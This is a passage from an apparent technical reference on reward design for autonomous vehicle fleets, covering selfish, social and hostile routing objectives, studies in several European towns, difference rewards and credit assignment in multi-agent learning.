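Now four of the drivers on the ring road switch to a fleet of autonomous vehicles, while the other 16 people keep to their usual roads. If the operator sends $k$ of its cars over the bridge, the fleet's total time is

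$$20(4 - k) + k(18 + k) = 80 - 2k + k^2$$

The operator's choice of $k$ depends on its objective:

| Objective | Fleet cars on the bridge | Fleet's total | Other drivers' total | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the fleet's time | 1 | 79 | 312 | 391 |
| Minimise everyone's time | 0 | 80 | 304 | 384 |
| Maximise the other drivers' time | 4 | 88 | 336 | 424 |

The selfish fleet saves itself one minute and adds eight minutes to the other drivers' travel time. The hostile fleet lengthens its own travel time by eight minutes to add 32 to theirs. An altruistic fleet, which minimises only the other drivers' time, would keep its cars off the bridge, as the social fleet in the second row does.

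A selfish fleet can also help everybody. Suppose the drivers had erred in the other direction and put 12 vehicles on the bridge, so that it took 22 minutes to cross. If four of those vehicles became a selfish fleet, the operator would leave one on the bridge and move three to the ring road. The fleet's total travel time would fall from 88 minutes to 79, and the other drivers' total would fall from 336 to 312. The reward and the final traffic are the same as before, but the other drivers benefit because the bridge had been overcrowded.

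### When the other drivers adapt

The small fleet's gain depends on the other drivers staying where they are. With one fleet car added to the original eight, the bridge takes 19 minutes. A driver who notices this switches from the ring road to the bridge, which then takes 20 minutes, and the fleet's total returns to 80 minutes. No matter how the operator distributes its four cars, fully rational drivers fill the bridge until it is no faster than the ring road.

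That requires enough independent drivers to fill the bridge. Suppose the fleet has 14 cars and only 6 people choose their own route, all of whom take the bridge. A selfish operator sends 2 cars with them, so the bridge takes 18 minutes. The six drivers each save 2 minutes compared with the user equilibrium, and the fleet's average falls from 20 minutes to 19.7. The operator keeps its other 12 cars on the ring road because sending another would slow the fleet's cars already on the bridge. An operator minimising everyone's time would keep all 14 on the ring road, which would cut the drivers' trips to 16 minutes and leave its own passengers at 20.

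In this example the total stays at 400 minutes until the fleet makes up half the traffic. It then falls to 384 with 14 cars and to the optimum of 375 with all 20. Toso, Parise and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency* that such thresholds exist in more general networks. They measure efficiency by the price of anarchy, the total travel time at equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. Here it starts at 400/375, or about 1.07.

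Toso and colleagues' theorem covers networks with one origin and one destination, a selfish fleet, and drivers who always take the fastest route. If independent drivers use every route the fleet uses at some fleet size, then a smaller fleet, or none at all, gives the same price of anarchy. This is because replacing some of the fleet's cars with independent drivers on the same routes doesn't change the number of vehicles on each road, so travel times stay the same. The new drivers are already on the fastest routes, so they have no reason to switch. Toso and colleagues show that the remaining fleet cars have no reason to switch either. In their example with three parallel roads, this holds for fleets of up to about 25% of traffic.

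They also proved that on parallel roads, under some conditions on how delay grows with traffic, a larger fleet never raises the price of anarchy. They could not extend this result to every network with one origin and one destination. Battifarano and Qian had already shown that it is false in general for networks with several origins and destinations, so a city can't rely on a growing selfish fleet to make its traffic more efficient.

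Even a few cars can gain by leaving an exact user equilibrium together if traffic lights adapt to demand. Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski (2025), in *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong*, simulated 15 vehicles with a choice of two routes and an adaptive traffic light. All 15 started on the same route, and none could arrive sooner by switching alone. After ten of them became autonomous, three of the ten could all arrive sooner by switching together. This delayed the vehicles that stayed on the original route and increased total travel time. The method checks every combination of route choices, which is 32,768 for 15 vehicles and two routes, so a real fleet would need a way to find such groups with less computation.

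### Six objectives in a Hungarian town

A reward function can express all these objectives with a few weights. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, gave each vehicle a cost to minimise:

$$C = w_1 T_{\text{own}} + w_2 T_{\text{group}} + w_3 T_{\text{others}} + w_4 T_{\text{all}}$$

$T_{\text{own}}$ is the vehicle's own travel time. The other three terms are the average travel times of the autonomous vehicles, of the human drivers, and of everyone. A negative weight on one of these averages makes the vehicle try to increase it.

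The simulation covered 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small town in Hungary, during one busy hour. Each driver had a fixed origin, destination and departure time, and a choice of three routes. The drivers learned from experience for the first 1,000 days. Autonomous vehicles then replaced 377 of them, just under a third, and only these vehicles learned for the next 3,000 days. Both the vehicles and the remaining drivers learned for the last 2,000 days.

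No operator coordinated the vehicles. Each trained its own neural network by deep Q-learning, in which the network estimates the result of each possible choice. Before choosing, a vehicle received a summary of the routes taken by recent departures on the same trip. Akman and colleagues ran each of six behaviours three times. The table compares average travel times at the end with those before the autonomous vehicles arrived:

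| Behaviour | Own, group, others, all | Autonomous vehicles | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Collaborative | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Competitive | 2, 0, −1, 0 | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Social | 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Altruistic | 0, 0, 0, 1 | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Malicious | 0, 0, −1, 0 | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

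The first four behaviours had almost the same results, despite their very different names. The autonomous vehicles crowded onto the best routes, and some human drivers moved to worse ones. This is probably because the formula adds one vehicle's own time to averages over many vehicles. Each average covers the traffic within five minutes either side of the vehicle's departure, typically about 200 vehicles. A social vehicle will therefore save itself one minute unless the others would lose about 200 minutes in total, so in practice it is selfish. The social operator in the bridge example instead added up everyone's minutes and counted them equally.

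The altruistic vehicles had the opposite problem, because their reward was everyone's average travel time, which one vehicle's choice of route hardly changes. They raised that average by 7%, although they could have left it roughly unchanged by driving as the people they replaced had done. The result therefore shows a failure to learn, and is little evidence of what an altruistic fleet would do if it learned successfully. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) proves that altruistic vehicles choosing their own routes reach the same equilibrium as a centrally managed fleet, provided that travel times are convex, meaning that each extra vehicle adds at least as much delay as the one before.

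The malicious vehicles found a way to slow others down. On one of the four trips, many of them took the longest route, which has priority where it meets the other routes near the destination. That could leave queues on the roads that have to give way. They delayed the human drivers more once those drivers started learning again, but their own trips lengthened far more than anyone else's.

Akman and colleagues report that training was least stable for competitive vehicles and attribute this to the difficulty of the task. The scale of the rewards may be part of the cause. They meant the sizes of the weights to add up to 1 for every behaviour, so that the rewards would be on the same scale, but the competitive weights are 2 and −1, whose sizes add up to 3. Larger rewards also make training errors look larger.

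The averages combine trips with different results. Under every behaviour, human drivers on some of the four trips lost time while others were unaffected or gained time. Psarou and colleagues found a similar overall pattern in a test with 1,035 vehicles and 306 different trips in the German city of Ingolstadt. When selfish autonomous vehicles made up 40% of the traffic, their travel times fell by 3.7% and other drivers' rose by 1.7%, while the average for everyone fell by 0.5%. Adding a small penalty for the delay each vehicle causes reduced the increase for other drivers to 1.1%.

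### Five strategies for a central operator

An operator that controls all its cars avoids the learning problem, because it can calculate the effect of moving a hundred of them at once. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, simulate such an operator on the network with two routes described at the start of this reference. A route with free-flow time $t^0$, capacity $Q$ and $q$ vehicles takes

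$$t = t^0\left(1 + \left(\frac{q}{Q}\right)^2\right)$$

When empty, the short route takes 5 minutes and the long route takes 15. Their capacities are 500 and 800. After 200 days, some of the 1,000 drivers become a fleet, and the operator splits the fleet between the routes to minimise a weighted sum of its total travel time and that of the human drivers.

The two studies use these names differently. Jamróz and colleagues call a fleet altruistic if it counts only the human drivers' time, and social if it counts everyone's. Akman and colleagues use "altruistic" for a fleet that counts everyone's time.

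| Strategy | Weight on the fleet | Weight on human drivers | Small fleet | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | Fleet gains, drivers lose | Drivers gain more than the fleet |
| Social | 1 | 1 | Fleet loses, drivers gain | Traffic reaches the system optimum |
| Altruistic | 0 | 1 | Fleet loses, drivers gain | Very costly for the fleet |
| Malicious | 0 | −1 | Similar to selfish | Traffic swings between routes, everyone slower |
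| Disruptive | 1 | −9 | Similar to selfish | Traffic swings between routes, everyone slower |

The travel-time formula helps explain these results. At the user equilibrium, about 755 drivers would take the short route and both routes would take 16.4 minutes. At the system optimum, about 597 would take the short route. Their trips would last 12.1 minutes and those on the long route 18.8, for an average of 14.8. In the simulation, the number on the short route falls between these two figures, because some drivers prefer the long route and all of them occasionally pick a route at random. With the default settings, about 664 should take the short route on a typical day. Their trips would last 13.8 minutes and those on the long route 17.6, for an average of 15.1.

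A small selfish fleet takes advantage of this difference by putting all its cars on the short route. If it makes up 10% of traffic, its passengers' trips average 14.2 minutes by the same formulas, and everyone else's average rises from 15.1 to about 15.3. As the fleet grows, its own cars start to delay one another, so the operator moves some of them to the long route, which eases congestion on the short route for everyone. According to Jamróz and colleagues, human drivers have shorter trips than the fleet's passengers once the fleet exceeds about 25% of traffic. The theorem by Toso and colleagues also has a 25% threshold, but it marks the fleet share at which total travel time first changes, on a different network with perfectly rational drivers.

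A social fleet instead sends its cars down the long route. By these formulas, a fleet making up about 22% of traffic would be enough to reach the system optimum. Its passengers would take 18.8 minutes instead of 15.1 so that other drivers could take 13.7. The average across all travellers would fall by only about 0.3 minutes. Passengers would seem to have little reason to pay for such a ride unless the operator or the city compensated them.

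### Perception, congestion and fairness

Jamróz and colleagues varied how much drivers' tastes and judgements differ. When the differences are small, drivers stay close to the user equilibrium, so neither route is much faster and a small fleet can save little time by switching. A large selfish fleet then improves trips for both its passengers and the human drivers, who gain more. When the differences are large, drivers split almost evenly between the two routes. With 500 on each, the short route takes 10 minutes and the long one 20.9, so a small fleet can save its passengers a lot of time.

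A driver on the long route may prefer it, so the researchers also compared perceived travel times, which include each driver's fixed preference for a route. The effects on human drivers were generally very similar.

The effect of a selfish fleet also depends on congestion. In light traffic, the fleet gains considerably at the drivers' expense, and the drivers lose more as the fleet grows. In moderate traffic, a large selfish fleet shortens the drivers' trips. In very heavy traffic, it makes almost no difference which group a person belongs to, because neither route has spare capacity.

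Travel times are also less equal at the system optimum than at the user equilibrium. Jamróz and colleagues measure inequality by the standard deviation of everyone's travel time on a given day. It would be zero at the user equilibrium, about 1.8 minutes with the default drivers and 3.3 minutes at the system optimum. The 40% of people on the long route would need 18.8 minutes at the optimum instead of 16.4 at the user equilibrium, whereas in the bridge example nobody lost time by moving to the optimum.

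Measuring travel times one day at a time exaggerates the unfairness within a fleet. The simulated operator assigns its cars to the two routes at random each day, so a passenger who has a slow trip on Monday may have a fast one on Tuesday, and over a year the passengers' averages are nearly equal. Random assignment does not reduce the inequality between the fleet and other drivers. To limit that, an operator could add the difference between the two groups' average travel times to its cost function.

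### Fleets that compete for passengers

Nobody could leave the fleet in the experiments described so far, but in another experiment Jamróz and colleagues let people switch every day. People consider switching only if they expect to save more than a minute, and an expected saving of 10 minutes gives them a 50% chance of switching that day. When riding in an autonomous car had no benefit besides saving time, a selfish fleet typically settled at about 20% of traffic, a share at which it gains at other drivers' expense. The malicious and disruptive fleets ended with the largest market shares. An operator can attract passengers by making independent driving worse as well as by making its own service faster.

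A fleet operator may disrupt traffic even without a hostile objective. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) models an operator that maximises its number of customers. If everyone has the same attitude to automated driving, the operator can often win the whole market by copying the routes that drivers would have chosen. But if attitudes differ, it may attract more customers by making traffic unpredictable.

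Suppose a fleet carries 20 people, one per car, over two identical roads. Each road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every car on it, so if the fleet splits the cars evenly, every trip takes 20 minutes. Five customers dislike automated cars and will stay only if the fleet saves them 5 minutes over driving themselves. The other fifteen dislike driving and would accept a trip 5 minutes longer. An even split saves the five no time, so they leave. To keep them, the operator picks a road at random each morning, sends the fifteen down it and sends the five down the other. The fifteen then take 25 minutes and the five take 15. Anyone who leaves the fleet can't know which road will be quiet, so they can expect a trip of about 20 minutes on either. All 20 customers stay, but total travel time rises from 400 minutes to 450.

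Customers stay with the fleet because its pattern is random. If the pattern were fixed, they could leave and take the quiet road. Jamróz and colleagues point out that on such roads, independent drivers would have to set off much earlier to be on time on most days, even if the average trip took no longer. A reward based on average travel time would miss this, so a regulator would also need to check how much travel times vary from day to day.

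### Information, learning and demand

Jamróz and Kucharski (2025), in *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games*, say it is hardly realistic for the central operator to forecast other drivers' choices perfectly, but that this is a reasonable approximation where drivers take many days to react. A forecasting error can turn a small gain into a loss. If the selfish operator in the bridge example expected 8 drivers on the bridge and 10 turned up, its one car would take 21 minutes and lose a minute instead of gaining one. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) lists among the user equilibrium's assumptions that drivers know all the available routes and that traffic is stable over time. Perfect prediction isn't essential, since the vehicles in Csömör knew much less than the central operator and still shortened their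 trips by over 4%.

The studies differ most in how human drivers react. In Ingolstadt, drivers stopped learning once the autonomous vehicles arrived, which favours the vehicles. Jamróz and colleagues model drivers who learn slowly and only from their own trips. Toso and colleagues assume that drivers adapt perfectly, in which case a small fleet gains nothing. In Csömór's last phase, drivers had 2,000 days to adapt and still lost about 0.7%, but the model keeps some randomness in their choices however much they learn. Real drivers probably fall somewhere between these cases. The GPS data from Minneapolis–St. Paul suggest that a small fleet would find little to exploit on a typical trip.

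The losses are also small for each person. On a 24-minute commute, 0.7% is 10 seconds and 1.7% is 24 seconds. Few drivers would notice either, but in a city with a million such commutes a day, 10 seconds each adds up to about 2,800 hours.

All of these results come from equations or simulations, and most of the simulations come from one research group in Kraków. Its project, COeXISTENCE, set out to find situations in which machines improve traffic at people's expense, according to *Winning the urban mobility game with AI*, a page on CORDIS, the European Union's research database. The group therefore had good reason to study hostile fleets, but its choice of scenarios isn't evidence of how likely they are. The group also reports cases in which everybody gains.

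Every model here counts vehicles, so a full minibus counts the same as an empty taxi on its way to a customer. An operator could multiply each vehicle's travel time by the number of people in it. The social fleet would then give the faster road to the fullest vehicles.

The number of trips is also fixed, which may make a social fleet look more effective than it would be. In the bridge example, crossing the bridge takes 15 minutes at the system optimum. Suppose five people who used to take the train hear about this and start driving across. The bridge then carries 10 vehicles and the crossing takes 20 minutes, the same as before the operator held its cars back.

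## Dividing a collective reward among the vehicles

The altruistic cars in Csömör failed to learn because one car's choice of route hardly changed the average used in their reward. An operator can run into this problem whenever its cars learn separately. Even if it knows exactly what it wants from the whole fleet, it still has to decide what reward to give each car, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

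### One car in a thousand

If 1,000 cars all receive the fleet's average travel time as a penalty, a car that finds a route one minute faster, without delaying anyone, lowers the penalty by only 0.001 minutes. If weather, roadworks and the other 999 cars typically make the average vary by half a minute from day to day, the car would have to try each of the two routes for about two million days to distinguish the improvement from this variation. Using the total travel time instead doesn't help, because it multiplies both the car's effect and the daily variation by 1,000.

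If each car's reward depends only on its own travel time, the reward counts every minute the car saves in full but leaves out the delay it causes others. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, show that cars pursuing such rewards can make the fleet's total worse, even though the individual rewards add up to that total.

In their example, six drivers can choose between two highways. Each highway has a narrow stretch, which takes 10 minutes times the number of cars on it, and a wide stretch, which takes 50 minutes plus 1 minute per car. With three cars on each highway, every trip takes 83 minutes. A new link then lets drivers use both narrow stretches and skip the wide ones. The link takes 10 minutes plus 1 minute per car.

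The first driver to use the new road needs 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 minutes and saves 2. But three other drivers now share their narrow stretch with a fourth car and lose 10 minutes each, while two others gain a minute each on the wide stretch the driver left. The other drivers lose a net 28 minutes. If everyone keeps choosing selfishly, two drivers end up on each of the three routes and every trip takes 92 minutes. This is Braess' paradox, in which a new road makes every trip longer.

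### Subtracting the result without the car

Wolpert and Tumer's solution is the difference reward. They call it the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him. Let $G$ be the group's result, $z$ everyone's choices and $z_{-i}$ the same choices with car $i$ removed. The car's reward is

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

The second term does not depend on the route car $i$ takes, because the car is absent from it. If the car switches from route $a$ to route $b$, the second term therefore cancels:

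$$D_i(b) - D_i(a) = G(b) - G(a)$$

With the difference reward, a switch that raises the car's reward raises the group's result by the same amount. The shared reward has this property too, but the difference reward contains less noise. In the example with a bridge and a ring road, suppose fog adds 3 minutes to each of 15 trips on the ring road. The fleet's total rises by 45 minutes, and so does every car's shared penalty. A car on the bridge keeps the same difference reward, because the 45 minutes appear in both terms and cancel.

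When $G$ is minus the total travel time, the difference reward has a simple meaning. With $x$ cars on the bridge, each crossing takes $10 + x$ minutes. Removing one car leaves $x - 1$ cars, which take $9 + x$ minutes each. The penalty for being on the bridge is therefore

$$-D_i = x(10 + x) - (x - 1)(9 + x) = (10 + x) + (x - 1)$$

The first bracket is the car's own travel time. The second is its marginal cost, which is one minute of delay for each other car on the bridge. The fifth car's penalty is 15 + 4 = 19 minutes, less than the 20 minutes the ring road takes, but the sixth car's would be 16 + 5 = 21. So if cars count the delay they impose, five will take the bridge, which is the system optimum, without being told what the optimum is. They would also stay off the new link in the highway example, because the first car to use it would save itself 2 minutes and delay the others by a total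 of 28.

Economists have long proposed charging drivers for the same quantity. A bridge toll worth 4.5 minutes would make the fifth driver's trip equivalent to 19.5 minutes and the sixth driver's to 20.5, so only five human drivers would cross, too. At the federal value of $21.80 an hour, the toll would be $1.64. A driver whose time is worth twice as much would treat it as only 2.25 minutes and cross anyway. A difference reward avoids this problem because the penalty is already in minutes and nobody pays it, though the passengers on the ring road still have the slower trip.

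The proof requires that the car's choice not affect the second term. If cars that leave later see where this one went and change their routes, those changes are also effects of its choice. Wolpert and Tumer's full definition therefore removes everything the car influences, including later traffic. In practice they could only estimate what the car influenced, and they sometimes deliberately ignored minor effects to reduce noise.

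On a shared road, the most important response to a fleet car's route may come from human drivers, who can fill the gap when the car stays off the bridge. A counterfactual that keeps everyone else's route fixed leaves out this response, so it gives the car too much credit for staying away. The difference reward also evaluates one car at a time, so it can miss improvements that require several cars to switch routes together.

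Wolpert and Tumer tested their method on simulated computer networks, in which routers sent packets of data instead of cars. When every router chose the lowest-cost path for its own packets, the cost per packet was up to 32% higher than with their method. Routers using their method also almost always avoided Braess' paradox, although they had only rough estimates of the costs.

### A thousand commuters

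*Aligning social welfare and agent preferences to alleviate traffic congestion* (Tumer, Welch and Agogino, 2008) compared the three kinds of reward directly. In the simulation, 1,000 drivers each had a software agent that learned when to leave work. Each of the nine time slots could handle 250 drivers, and any extra drivers stayed on the road into the next slot. The city's score was highest when many drivers got through in the popular slots without overloading them.

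Across several versions of the experiment, agents that all received the city's score reached 63–68% of the best possible result, about the same as choosing at random (62–64%). Agents rewarded for the value of their own slot reached 48–72%. In one version, these agents did well for about 70 rounds while the popular slots were filling up, then the score fell as more agents crowded into them. Agents with the difference reward reached 93–96%.

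In another version, all 1,000 drivers wanted to arrive in the same slot. Agents rewarded for their own driver's punctuality reached 75–80% of the best possible punctuality score, while agents with a difference reward reached about 90%. The average driver was more punctual when agents also counted the lateness they caused other drivers. Each agent estimated this lateness from the slots its own driver had occupied, without rerunning the traffic.

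Some drivers may not gain even when the average driver does, and Tumer and colleagues acknowledge that someone might do better by ignoring the agent's advice. A fleet operator can make its cars follow the software, but passengers may leave if the cars keep taking them on slower routes.

### A network where selfish and social aims agree

Adding a social term to a car's reward can change the car's objective or help it learn to meet the objective it already had. In their 2025 study of social awareness, Psarou and colleagues isolated the second effect using a network with two routes and 22 drivers, ten of whom switched to autonomous cars. One route was slightly longer but had priority where the two met. Total travel time was lowest when everyone took the shorter route, and no driver could gain by leaving it, so the user equilibrium was also the system optimum.

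The researchers gave each car a penalty for its own travel time plus a weighted penalty for the delay it caused. The table shows the average travel times in seconds after training, when the social term covered everyone on the road and the traffic simulation had no randomness:

| Learning method | Fleet, selfish | Fleet, social | Humans, selfish | Humans, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound | 65.7 | 57.9 | 65.1 | 51.2 |
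| Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation | 62.0 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 51.1 |
| Deep Q-learning | 64.1 | 59.2 | 70.3 | 51.7 |

A likely reason for the improvement is that a car on the wrong route delayed everyone who had to give way to it. The car's own trip became only a little longer, but the delay to others was large, so the social term made the mistake much easier to detect.

To stop extreme values from dominating, the researchers passed each driver's delay through the hyperbolic tangent, which rises quickly and then levels off at 1. As a side effect, a car can score better by delaying one driver for a long time than by delaying two drivers briefly. Delaying one driver by 10 units incurs a penalty of 1.0, while delaying two drivers by 1 unit each incurs 1.5. The 2026 version of the reward omits this step.

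Psarou and colleagues also argue that the social term leaves the equilibrium unchanged. Their proof assumes that any switch that benefits the car making it also benefits everyone else. This assumption fails on the bridge, where the sixth car saves 4 minutes but adds 5 to the others' trips. The social term is useful there because it changes the equilibrium.

The same study tested ten cars among 111 vehicles in Saint-Arnoult, a French town, where the equilibrium and the optimum differ. After 300 days of training, the social term had reduced everyone's total travel time by 5 seconds out of 27,494, which is less than the variation between runs. The ten cars together saved 7 seconds, nearly all of it on one car's trip.

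### Ingolstadt and Provins

The 2026 study by Psarou and colleagues is a more demanding test. Besides the Ingolstadt network from the previous section, it uses that of Provins in France, with 523 vehicles. Each vehicle makes one trip a day at a fixed time and has four routes to choose from. The reward of car $i$ is

$$r_i = -e_i - \beta\, m_i, \qquad m_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \big(e_j - e_j^{-i}\big)$$

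Here $e_i$ is the car's own travel time, $e_j$ is another vehicle's travel time on the same day, and $e_j^{-i}$ is what that vehicle's time would have been without car $i$. With a weight $\beta$ of 1, the formula is the difference reward for total travel time. With a weight of 0.1, a car would impose up to 10 minutes of delay on others to save itself one minute.

When the researchers rerun the day without car $i$, all the other vehicles set out at the same times and take the same routes as before.

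Human drivers first learn their routes for 300 days. Then some of them switch to autonomous cars, and the remaining drivers stop learning but still choose routes with some randomness. Each autonomous car trains its own policy for 10,000 days with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes choices more likely if they earned high rewards. Before choosing, the car receives an estimate of the travel time on each route, based on vehicles that left earlier on the same trip. The results come from another 100 days without learning, averaged over three repetitions.

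The table shows how much time people in Ingolstadt saved, as a percentage of their travel time before the change, when the fleet made up 40% of traffic. Negative numbers mean longer trips. The weight was 0.1 for the cars with the social term.

| Fleet cars with the social term | Other drivers | Whole fleet | Cars with the term | Cars without it | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.66 ± 0.19 | +3.74 ± 0.75 | – | +3.74 | +0.50 ± 0.41 |
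| All | −1.06 ± 0.17 | +3.79 ± 0.71 | +3.79 | – | +0.88 ± 0.39 |
| Most influential 40% | −1.25 ± 0.17 | +3.78 ± 0.73 | +3.30 | +4.10 | +0.76 ± 0.38 |
| Most influential 10% | −1.50 ± 0.19 | +3.78 ± 0.74 | −0.18 | +4.21 | +0.61 ± 0.40 |
| Random 10% | −1.60 ± 0.18 | +3.75 ± 0.72 | +3.45 | +3.78 | +0.54 ± 0.39 |

The clearest result is that other drivers' loss falls by 0.60 percentage points when all the cars have the social term. This drop is about three times the variation between repetitions and amounts to about 9 seconds on a 24-minute commute.

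With the social term, the fleet helped other drivers at no visible loss to itself. Nearly all of the overall 0.38-point improvement comes from these other drivers, who make up 60% of the traffic. Psarou and colleagues also conclude that the fleet itself is better off, but the table can't support that claim, because the fleet's saving rises by only 0.05 points and the standard deviation between repetitions is over 0.7.

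In Provins, too, cars with a weight of 0.1 did slightly better on average than selfish ones, and other drivers lost less.

### Higher weights

Raising the weight to 0.2 in Ingolstadt increased other drivers' saving by 0.1 percentage points but cut the fleet's by 1.3 points. The average saving for everyone fell by 0.5 points, to slightly below its level with a selfish fleet. At a weight of 0.5, the fleet's saving and the average for everyone were lower still. In Provins, a weight of 1 nearly closed the gap between the fleet and the other drivers but lengthened both the fleet's trips and the average trip.

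The theory predicts otherwise. In the bridge example, a weight of 0.4 would put seven cars on the bridge, for a total of 379 minutes, and a weight of 1 would put five there, for the minimum total of 375. The total would rise again only for weights well above 1. A weight of 3, for example, would leave three cars on the bridge, for a total of 379.

Noise may explain this. Removing one car can change who catches a green light several streets away, and the marginal cost sums the resulting changes in travel time over 1,034 other vehicles. If each travel time shifted at random by about a second, the sum would typically be off by about 32 seconds. A weight of 0.1 would add only about 3 seconds of noise to the reward, but a weight of 1 would add all 32, enough to hide the difference between two similar routes.

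Another possible explanation is that the counterfactual leaves out part of each car's effect. Fleet cars that depart later can react to recent travel times, but the rerun keeps their routes fixed. Psarou and colleagues did not test either explanation. Averaging the marginal cost over several days, or training for longer, would help show whether noise is responsible.

An operator also can't assume that a very low weight is safe. Psarou and colleagues (2025) cite research on tolls by Sharon and colleagues, which found that underestimating the marginal cost can leave traffic no better than with no toll.

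### Passengers who bear the cost

Rerunning every day once for each fleet car takes a lot of computation, so Psarou and colleagues tried calculating the marginal cost for only some of the cars. They first simulated 800,000 days with varied combinations of routes. For each car, they compared the average total travel time on days when it took its first route, its second and so on. If these averages differed a lot, they ranked the car as influential.

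Giving the social term to the most influential 40% of cars preserved about two thirds of the benefit to other drivers. This took 1.66 million reruns plus the 800,000 days of sampling, about 40% fewer runs than giving it to the whole fleet. When only the most influential 10% had the term, other drivers gained 0.16 points compared with a fully selfish fleet, which is within the variation between repetitions.

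The passengers in that 10% had trips 0.18% longer than before they switched to autonomous cars, while the rest of the fleet saved 4.21%. Part of this gap could come from the trips themselves, and the study doesn't report how much the same cars would have saved under a selfish reward. When the researchers gave the term to a random 10%, those cars saved 3.45%, only slightly less than the others.

The previous section described an operator that assigns cars to slow roads at random, so that its passengers take turns. A car's influence probably depends on where and when it travels, so ranking cars by influence instead would send the same commuters on the slower routes every day. An operator could compensate them, or alternate between groups of cars with similar influence.

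Operators could also reduce the computation without leaving any cars out. In *Modeling Difference Rewards for Multiagent Learning*, Proper and Tumer trained a model to predict the group's result, which made difference rewards quick to compute in two air traffic control problems. In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues combined difference rewards with potential-based shaping, the safe form of extra reward that Ng and colleagues described. This shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged, but choosing a good potential requires knowledge of the traffic.

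### Letting the algorithm divide the credit

An operator can let the learning algorithm work out how much each car contributed to the collective reward, instead of designing a separate reward for each car. The simplest approach, independent learning, skips this step. Each car has its own learner, which treats the other cars as part of the environment.

A central critic is a network used only during training. It receives more information than any single car has, such as what other cars observe, and predicts the fleet's reward for the day. If the reward is higher than predicted, training makes each car more likely to repeat the choices it made. After training, each car chooses from its own observations. The critic can filter out variation it can predict, such as the effect of fog, but this alone doesn't separate one car's contribution from another's.

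Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, adds that separation. The critic keeps the other cars' choices fixed and compares the car's route with the average over all the routes it might have taken. Suppose four cars are on the bridge and a fifth is equally likely to take either road. The total is 375 minutes if it crosses and 376 if it doesn't, so the average is 375.5. Crossing earns +0.5 and staying away earns −0.5, a difference of one minute, as with the difference reward. Psarou and colleagues note that COMA has to evaluate every alternative route, while their method only has to remove the car once.

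Value decomposition methods train the cars' networks to split the group's reward among the cars. In the simplest version, each car's network assigns a value to each of its routes, and training adjusts the networks until the values of the chosen routes add up to the group's reward. QMIX, a more flexible version, replaces the sum with a learned formula whose output never falls when one car's value rises. In both versions, each car can choose its own highest-valued route separately, and the resulting combination has the highest predicted group reward.

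These methods have difficulty representing congestion. Suppose two cars together earn 10 points if exactly one takes a short cut, 6 if neither does and 0 if both do. The short cut is good for one car only if the other doesn't take it, so giving each route a fixed value can't represent all four combinations, even with QMIX's formula. The problem is smaller if the second car can see what the first one chose.

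### Results on the Urban Routing Benchmark

In the main test of the Urban Routing Benchmark, human drivers spend 200 days settling on their routes. Then 40% of them switch to autonomous cars, which learn for 6,000 days to reduce their own delay. COeXISTENCE-PROJECT's *Urban Routing Benchmark*, the developers' code page, gives results averaged over five runs. The table shows the autonomous cars' average travel time in minutes after training. IPPO and MAPPO are versions of proximal policy optimisation, and IQL is a form of Q-learning.

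| Method | St. Arnoult | Provins | Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers before the switch | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |
| Independent learning (IPPO) | 3.33 | 2.98 | 4.71 |
| Independent learning (IQL) | 3.53 | 3.01 | 4.81 |
| Central critic (MAPPO) | 3.51 | 3.05 | 4.82 |
| Value decomposition (QMIX) | 3.21 | 3.14 | 4.87 |
| Random routes | 3.58 | 3.04 | 4.81 |
| Greedy, a simple central method | 3.01 | 2.74 | 4.24 |

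QMIX was the only learning method that beat the human average in any run. It did so in four of the five runs in St. Arnoult, but its mean over all five was slower than the human average, probably because the fifth run went badly. In the other two towns, it did worse than choosing routes at random. The central critic was no better than independent learning with IPPO in any of the three towns.

Even the four wins are doubtful. With the Greedy method in St. Arnoult, the autonomous cars averaged 3.01 minutes and the other drivers 3.24, but the average for everyone was 3.15, the same as before the switch. This suggests that the people who switched already had shorter trips. If so, their trips took about 3.01 minutes before the switch, and QMIX probably made them slower even in most of the runs counted as wins. Comparing each car with the driver it replaced would avoid this problem.

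Learning also delayed the remaining human drivers. In Ingolstadt, they accumulated five to nine times as much delay during training with the four learning methods as with Greedy. An operator that trained its fleet on real roads would impose this delay on the public without any later benefit. *Urban Routing Benchmark for RL-equipped Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues), which presents these results, lists credit assignment as an open challenge, along with large populations and restricted information.

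The 2026 study by Psarou and colleagues has since produced better results with a simpler algorithm. Its selfish cars learned independently, yet in Ingolstadt and Provins they had shorter trips than the drivers they replaced. But they trained for 10,000 days instead of 6,000, and the human drivers were easier to beat than the benchmark's because they chose with some randomness. Running REINFORCE against the benchmark's drivers would show how much of the improvement comes from the algorithm.

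## Fleet rewards for smoothing traffic and dispatching taxis

Fleet operators can also use collective rewards for purposes other than choosing routes. In November 2022, researchers tested one on a public motorway near Nashville by adding 100 cars to the morning rush hour. Many of the cars ran software trained to reduce the fuel used by both the car itself and the vehicles behind it.

### Stop-and-go waves

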